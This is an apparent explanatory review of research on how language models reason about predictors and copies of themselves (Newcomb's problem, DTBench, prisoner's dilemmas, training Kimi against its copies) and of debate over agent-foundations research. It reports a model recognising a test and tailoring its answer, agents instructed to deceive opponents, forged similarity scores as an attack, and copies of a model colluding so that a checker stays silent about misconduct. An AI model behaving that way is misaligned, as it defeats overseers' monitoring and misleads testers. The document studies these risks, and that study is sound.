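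Even where mistakes are harmless, the reward has to reflect what actually happened. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores its acts by their expected utility. Either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's can determine the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation. If the overseer follows CDT and scores each choice in Newcomb's problem before anyone opens the opaque box, she will always score two-boxing higher. An agent that learns from her scores will therefore take both boxes, however many times it finds the opaque one empty.

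## How do today's language models handle these problems?

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict human writing, which includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. Developers then train them further with rewards, which can favour one way of choosing over another. They don't program a decision theory into the models, so researchers have to test how the models handle decision problems involving predictors and copies. Some tests ask a model for its opinion about a problem, and others have it make the choice itself.

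### Questions about predictors and copies

The main question set is DTBench. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and published them with Emery Cooper and others in late 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 407 questions with a right answer and 130 about attitudes. Random guessing would score 40% on the questions with a right answer.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, give shortened examples of both questions with a right answer and attitude questions. In the first example, Alice will face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must decide whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. The answer depends on her decision theory. If she follows EDT and can see a full box, she will take both boxes, so the predictor leaves it empty. Wearing the mask would lead her to take only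 one box, so the predictor would fill it. If she follows CDT, the mask doesn't help, because she takes both boxes either way. In the attitude question, two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma. One chooses first, but the other doesn't observe the choice, and the model must pick "cooperate" or "defect".

In the 2024 study, models that scored higher on the questions with right answers, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to favour taking one box. Anthropic reported a similar trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. By August 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on the questions with right answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 98%.

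A current model that rejects causal decision theory (CDT) probably understands what CDT recommends. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note about training a model with rewards, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) as their preferred theory 100 times out of 100.

The attitude questions are harder to interpret. Among those on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, Cooper counted 13 where FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so a preference for FDT can't explain those disagreements. One resembles the smoking lesion problem, and Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking.

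Cooper set aside another 16 questions because someone could give the "CDT" answer without accepting CDT. One example in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* is whether an AI assistant must warn the programmer when it notices that a program will teach an agent to behave more as CDT prescribes. Opus answered "No" all four times, which may reflect its view of an assistant's duties more than its view of CDT.

### A million dollars or $1,001

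An informal test from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. The tester then asked whether they would still do so if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Qwen declined to answer.

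If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $991 on average, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 = $1,010. EDT and FDT both recommend taking both boxes at that accuracy, and one box is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Grok worked out roughly these figures and still took one box. The essay treats sticking to one box as a sign of principle, but Grok's choice looks more like attachment to a familiar answer than the use of a decision theory.

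All the models that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke. Taking one box and smoking is the combination FDT was designed to give, but it is also common among people who discuss these problems online. The essay lists training text and the preferences of the people who rate models' answers among the possible causes, but it used too few prompts per model to separate these explanations.

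### Telling a model how similar its partner is

In a game, a model has to act on its view. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them to maximise their own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The researchers also gave each model a percentage for how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions, and told it that the other player could see this information too. They varied the figure from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and collected ten answers at each step.

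| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Goes from no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, which it reaches between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
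| GPT-4o (2024) | Mixes both moves | Cooperates slightly more often |

The six models in the first row behave roughly as EDT recommends. Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability *s*, and otherwise chooses independently. The expected payoff from cooperating is then 2*s* − 1 higher than from defecting, whatever the other player does when choosing independently, so an EDT agent cooperates when *s* is above one half. When the researchers let Gemini reason for longer, it switched sharply between defecting and cooperating at *s* = 50%.

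The models also responded to the relative sizes of the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and a lone defector gets 6, the EDT threshold falls to 20%, and if those payoffs are 10 and 11, it falls to 10%. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the original payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and doing so made no real difference to the models' choices.

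Another language model checked the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Players often cited their own gain and hardly ever the total welfare of both. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini reasoned as a causal decision theorist would. Even at 100% similarity, it concluded that both players would defect because defecting is better whatever the other player does.

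*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that a model's stated reasons may differ from its actual ones. But the models' behaviour also changed when the payoffs changed, which supports the evidential explanation without relying on those stated reasons.

### Evidence or a persuasive label?

Other results don't fit EDT well. In one control, the models were told that their similarity score came from comparing two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, which had nothing to do with how either player thinks. An EDT agent would ignore such a score. Gemini and Claude cooperated more as it rose, much as they did with meaningful scores. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, though DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable.

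The models' choices also depended on wording. When the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, such as "20% different" instead of "80% similar", Gemma cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude always defected.

The researchers tried four other games. In one, each of three players can keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half before the players share it equally. The EDT threshold is again 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time and Claude never did. In the game of chicken, Gemma always drove straight at an opponent that was 0% similar. Gemma seems to have taken 0% similarity to guarantee that the other driver would do the opposite, when it should only mean that the two choose independently.

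Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented similarity scores with real ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the models' answers agreed so rarely that models shown the resulting scores nearly always defected. They earned an average of 1.02 points, barely more than they would get from mutual defection. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they rated it much higher and earned 1.62. However, their cooperation depended on a similarity rating that their actual answers didn't support.

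So several models can do the evidential calculation, but they are poor at judging whether a similarity score is evidence of anything. The experiment doesn't show whether they lean towards EDT or FDT, because both recommend cooperating with a player that shares one's way of deciding. The researchers chose the models partly for their cost, and those from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not the companies' strongest. Stronger models may examine the scores more critically.

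Language models don't seem to favour copies of themselves simply for being copies. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. When the other party's choices matched the model's own, the model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself.

Models can also infer similarity for themselves. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) apply their theory of agents that predict themselves to language models in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. Their players saw records of earlier play, and those that planned ahead settled into stable cooperation. But Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas when nothing has been added to encourage cooperation.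 What a model knows about its partner seems to greatly affect whether it cooperates.

### Reading the other player's program

Program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code, was a purely theoretical subject until models learned to write code well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and telltale class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

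This is easier than predicting how a program will respond to one's own, which is what FairBot has to do. In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs and revised them over ten matches, each time after reading the opponent's previous version. Some had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents, who could read their code and prepare countermeasures.

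### Training a model against its copies

The points in these games had no further consequences for the models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which points changed the model itself. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

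For each version of the game, the model produced 16 answers. The researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then trained the model to give above-average answers more often and the rest less often. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperator meets 11 cooperators (1 point each) and 4 defectors (−1 each), so it averages 7/15 = 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators (2 points each) and 3 defectors (0 each), so it averages 24/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training favours defection, as it does for any mixture of the two. Eventually every copy defects and scores 0, although all of them would have scored 1 by cooperating. Like the learners that end up taking both of Newcomb's boxes, this method compares acts while holding the rest of the policy fixed.

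The effect also appeared in Kimi's stated opinions. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. None of Kimi's answers before training agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but 18 out of 20 did afterwards.

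The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources. They think a company is very unlikely to train a model on exact copies of this game, and they expect more varied training to push models towards CDT less strongly, though companies may do far more of it. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding a model's behavior can change its stated decision theory, even if nobody intended that.

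A sample of Kimi's reasoning from the start of training also shows why a model's answer to a puzzle may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Kimi argued that the two copies would choose alike, but it also said that many such puzzles "are designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy". A model that recognises a test can give the answer it thinks the tester wants. To find out how it would behave elsewhere, researchers would need tasks that don't look like famous problems and in which defecting would help the model achieve an assigned goal.

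### Should copies cooperate?

Developers have reasons to want models that can cooperate with their copies. Many users may run the same model, and their agents will meet when they trade, share resources or divide up work. If each agent reasons that its own choice can't affect the other's, all their users may end up worse off. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument in a funding appeal that *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* quotes. Redwood also warns that agents that follow CDT can be exploited in the way the box seller exploits buyers, and that companies may train models towards CDT without noticing.

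The prisoner's dilemma leaves out everyone except the two players. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or other people, and that their shared mistakes could add up, for instance in financial markets. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work for misconduct. If the copies have goals the company doesn't share, the reasoning that lets them cooperate on a useful task could also lead the checker to keep quiet about any misconduct, expecting the other copy to do the same for it.

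Developers might try to prevent this by hiding from models that they are dealing with copies of themselves. The findings of Za and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't be enough, because models also cooperate with strangers they expect to choose as they do. Attackers could exploit the same tendency by showing an agent a forged similarity score, since several of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested accepted even random scores.

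## Has this research helped to align AI, and is it worth continuing?

There seems to be no public example of a company changing how it designs or oversees an AI system because of a result in agent foundations. The research has somewhat influenced how people test AI systems. Sceptics predicted in 2018 that the theory would come too late to matter, and MIRI's leaders reached a similar conclusion before ending their agent-foundations team in 2024. Other researchers continue the work, and some expect AI to help finish it.

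### The case against in 2018

In a 2018 online discussion, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, said he expected agent foundations to be of little help with the first powerful AI systems, partly because those systems might not resemble the good reasoners that MIRI studied. He thought ordinary machine-learning ideas were more useful than UDT or logical induction for understanding the Go-playing system AlphaGo. He also thought the problems looked so hard that researchers might not solve them before someone built powerful AI by other means.

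One participant replied that probability theory, game theory and CDT have a lot to do with how people build game-playing systems, and that if the study of embedded agents succeeded as well as those theories, it might become just as useful to engineers. Shah agreed that such success would prove him wrong, but said he would be surprised if powerful AI came soon.

Another participant compared the ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, an imaginary engine that turns heat into as much work as the laws of physics allow. No real engine matches it, but engineers can use it to calculate the limits of the engines they build. Shah wasn't sure that reasoning has an equivalent. Even if it does, researchers would have to find the ideal, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning, all before others built powerful AI without it.

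The same participant suggested that advanced agents will act more like ideal ones, because agents that fall short can be exploited. Shah accepted that advanced AI would be harder to exploit and so would have more consistent preferences. But he denied that its goal would have to be simple, or that it would have to choose by calculating the expected utility of every action.

Shah also argued that neglecting agent foundations for now does little harm if nobody can build powerful AI without it. The danger is that people can build powerful AI without it, and that this leads to catastrophe. Shah thought ordinary machine-learning methods would be enough to make the first powerful systems safe, and that people could then use those systems to help solve agent foundations before building much stronger ones.

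He seems to have been right about what the systems would look like. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that companies train on text and rewards, and the companies built them without a theory of embedded agents. But Bensinger feared this too when he warned of developers "flying blind". He and Shah agreed that people might build powerful AI without the theory, and the success of neural networks doesn't settle whether such systems can be made safe. Shah found it plausible that aligning AI far more capable than humans would require this kind of understanding, but also plausible that it wouldn't.

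### Dai's reassessment

MIRI described FDT, its version of UDT, as a clear advance. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai, who had proposed UDT in 2009, suggested that this was the wrong way to present the work, and that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented it as evidence of how puzzling decision theory is. There used to be one major open problem, the dispute between CDT and EDT. Dai listed seven more and knew of no definitive solution to any of them.

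One of the seven is about whether people can use the theory. A UDT agent knows its own source code, so it can treat whether its choice matches another agent's as a well-defined mathematical problem. People have no such description of themselves, and Dai asks how they should reason about these correlations. Language models may have much the same problem, since they don't normally have access to their own weights, the billions of numbers that determine what they do.

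Another problem concerns anthropic reasoning. UDT treats rival ways of reasoning from one's own existence as differences in what an agent prefers. Dai suspects that this sidesteps the problem, and asks where such preferences come from.

Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and had mostly given up decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. In 2019, one of Dai's reasons for studying decision theory had been to find out whether real progress was possible. By that standard, discovering seven new problems was worth the effort. But the discovery doesn't help someone who has to decide soon how an AI should behave, and it strengthens Shah's objection about time.

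### Why MIRI ended its team

According to MIRI's early 2024 account of its history, agent foundations became its main focus in 2013, but from 2017 to 2020 it prioritised a separate research programme that involved much more engineering. Soares was referring to this later programme when he wrote in December 2020 that MIRI's research push had "largely failed". The agent-foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

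In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, aiming to get governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and policymakers had been more willing to listen to warnings about extinction. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll that autumn about how long general AI would take to arrive, and their median answer was nine years. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent.

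Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new strategy. She thought MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning, and wanted it to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

In June 2024, MIRI announced that the agent-foundations team, which included Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set the team up, but rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal status but raise its own funds. They praised the team's work and did not suggest that its questions were the wrong ones.

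Some readers of the announcement objected. One pointed out that the benefit of pausing AI development is the time it gives people to do something else, and asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor research on problems it thinks someone has to solve. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

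Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research should be ready for a time when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, this reader decided that the team would be better off in its own organisation, where it could set its agenda and raise its own money, than in one that had lost hope in its work. The reader was helping to arrange this, but the team hadn't yet agreed on a leadership structure or an agenda.

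### Where the researchers went

By August 2024, Demski had been out of work for over a month. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski asked for donations and planned to continue much the same research. That research is about when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety, and more generally when one intelligence can trust another.

Demski had also grown tired of the secrecy around some of MIRI's research. People there assumed that "something would happen" if they came up with something good enough, but Demski was never clear on what that would be. Secrecy cut researchers off from outside feedback, which Demski thinks slowed them down a lot. If Demski is right, more time by itself might not have been enough, because MIRI lacked a clear plan for getting a discovery to the people who build AI.

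Grants and donations did fund Demski's work for 2025 and 2026, according to *Understanding Trust project update* (January 2026), which also requests funding for 2027. By then, Demski had mentored four people and published two papers on trust. The first treats self-modification as a special kind of action with effects the agent knows for certain. The second allows any action to carry some risk of disrupting the agent's own computation, which is more realistic for an agent that is part of the physical world.

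The field also still holds conferences. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, as well as fellowships at Dovetail, Altair's research group. In *ricraz's Shortform*, the researcher and donor Richard Ngo says he has become more sceptical about funding conferences in general, but is less worried about those on agent foundations.

Much larger sums are available for other kinds of safety research. Timaeus, which uses mathematical theory to study how neural networks develop during training, started in 2023 with $143,000 from donors in a programme run by the funding platform Manifund. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, it later merged with Resolution and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever in AI safety. So at least one major funder is willing to pay for mathematical work that applies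 to the systems companies are building.

### Signs of use

This research has most clearly influenced how developers and researchers test AI models. DTBench, the set of questions about predictors and copies, uses the kind of problem that agent foundations made prominent in AI research, and Anthropic reported how Claude Opus 4.7 reasons about such problems. Training Kimi against its own copies moved it towards CDT, which gives developers a practical reason to check for similar effects. But no company seems to have said that it changed a model because of such results.

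In a recent online debate, a critic complained that the field had never connected its idealised models to real systems. A researcher replied by citing their own earlier prediction that language models would do reasonably well, without special training, at a task based on Solomonoff induction. This is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Experiments suggest that the models do, which is evidence that we can learn something about trained networks from an idealised theory. But Solomonoff induction dates from the 1960s and is a theory of prediction, so the result lends little support to newer theories about choices and counterfactuals.

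A MIRI employee considers the agent-foundations team a clear success because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency. Even if that is true, people can adopt ideas in discussion without building anything differently.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance research community, argues that safety engineers need answers to the field's questions. Safety engineers start by drawing a boundary between everything the system's designer is responsible for and the environment. If the boundary is too small, they overlook some risks, and if it is too large, they have to deal with risks they can't control. The engineers then argue that the system is acceptably safe under particular conditions.

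Long thinks that anyone who applies these methods to a highly capable AI will immediately run into problems from agent foundations. A plausible example is the problem of deciding where an agent ends, because an AI agent might write new programs and start copies of itself. Engineers need a usable answer, but the field has no general method for drawing this boundary for an embedded agent.

Work on bargaining between AI systems also depends on developers taking an interest. *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, November 2026) sets out research on safe Pareto improvements to bargaining. DiGiovanni expects future AI systems to be better than people at making such improvements, but warns that people might rule the improvements out by making other commitments too early. This is more likely if the leading AI companies give the idea little attention.

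The theory's relevance to current systems is also easy to overstate. In his slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer, who developed the box seller example with Oesterheld, asks whether researchers move "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. He also asks whether agency is a good way of thinking about AI in the abstract.

### Can mathematics do without experiments?

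Altair defends the field's methods in *Agent foundations* (2025). He describes the field's aim as understanding agents, a real phenomenon, almost entirely through mathematics, and he has never felt the need to run an experiment. He thinks researchers already know the relevant laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what follows from them. Powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to experiment on, and he thinks current models don't display what he wants to understand.

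Altair's main comparison is with the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what computers can and can't do, and Altair doubts that experiments played any part. People also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

In a reply, someone outside AI safety calls this a biased sample, because people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may also be unusual among intuitive ideas in having a neat formal definition, and it isn't clear that agency will have one.

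The critic adds that researchers can already study agents, since humans pursue goals and current AI models do so to some extent. People have little reason to trust a theory that covers neither when it is applied to the first dangerous AI. The critic most wants to know which parts of a system's behaviour fit a model of it as an agent, and doubts that anyone can find out without new data.

Another reader defended Altair by listing discoveries that began with thought alone, including Einstein's work on simultaneity. Most experiments lead nowhere too, and a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic answered that physicists accepted these theories only after observations confirmed them.

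The critic has the better argument about current models. Altair may be right that no existing system is the kind of agent he wants to explain, but researchers can already train a model and see which way its reasoning about copies changes. Such experiments can show whether a proposed definition of a correct counterfactual describes anything that trained systems do, although they can't supply the definition.

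### A theory of agency or a safer agent?

Altair wants to explain agency in general. Cole Wyeth, who also works in the field, doubts that this is the best route to safe AI. Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (2026) examines its title phrase, which members of the field often use to argue for delaying AI until they have done more mathematics. Wyeth is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word. Economics, statistics, game theory and other subjects already share powerful concepts for describing agents. Agency may be like life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but also many different mechanisms that no single elegant theory covers.

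Wyeth expects a neat theory for ideal agents with unlimited resources but not for real ones, and suspects that people could build an AI that improves itself with very little theory, as they seem to be doing now. Wyeth therefore thinks researchers should work on the gaps in understanding that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for an AI to reliably let people correct it, and how to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read. Wyeth makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism, and thinks they are good enough at studying agency as a whole to continue.

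Critics replied that flaws in a theory are often clues to a better one. Physicists would have missed relativity if they had settled for the equations for space and time that worked well before Einstein. Wyeth finds the moon landings a better comparison, because making AI safe is an engineering goal, even if reaching it requires new science. Another reader accepted the comparison but thought AI safety had only reached the equivalent of the basic equation of rocket flight.

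People who disagree about whether there is a general theory of agency could still agree on much of the research. A theory of when an AI will accept correction, for example, would be useful even if no general theory exists. But those who believe there is one to find have more reason to work on questions that no current system needs answered, such as the five-and-ten problem.

### Leaving the rest to AI

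Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, responds to the objection about time in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). If powerful AI is close, human researchers may never finish a theory of agents, but AIs might. Nesov argues that people can direct these AIs better, and rely less on their judgement about what to study, if someone has already stated the problems clearly and made partial progress. Nesov applies this to decision theory in particular, because research on today's language models is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

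Shah had also hoped that early AI systems would help solve agent foundations, but saw this as a reason to work on machine learning first, whereas Nesov sees it as a reason to keep working on theory now.

One reader agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. The work also takes time away from monitoring existing systems and from policy. If the theory is misguided, it could mislead the AI that continues it. Another reader doubted that people could trust AIs to do this research at all, since the AIs might be misaligned.

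AI companies might decide not to use computing power for decision theory, so one reader advised researchers to make their work credible to the companies' leaders. Others replied that anyone can use a public model for their own research, as long as companies keep selling access to their best models.

The theorists who answered *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question from March 2026, had found AI helpful for finding known results, writing code and sometimes completing technical proofs. For new theory, one pair of researchers found it "almost always useless", complaining that models produced relevant-sounding words without coherent ideas. An AI that is excellent at proving theorems can still need someone to decide which theorem would help. The pair later began testing newer models, including Claude Fable, which were better at what earlier models could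 already do, but they hadn't reached a conclusion about new theory.

For now, the case for continuing is stronger for some parts of the field than for others. Clear definitions, known counterexamples and explanations of why earlier proposals failed would help an AI continue the work, and would be cheap to produce compared with most safety research. It is harder to justify spending years on a proof that an AI may soon be able to find in a day.
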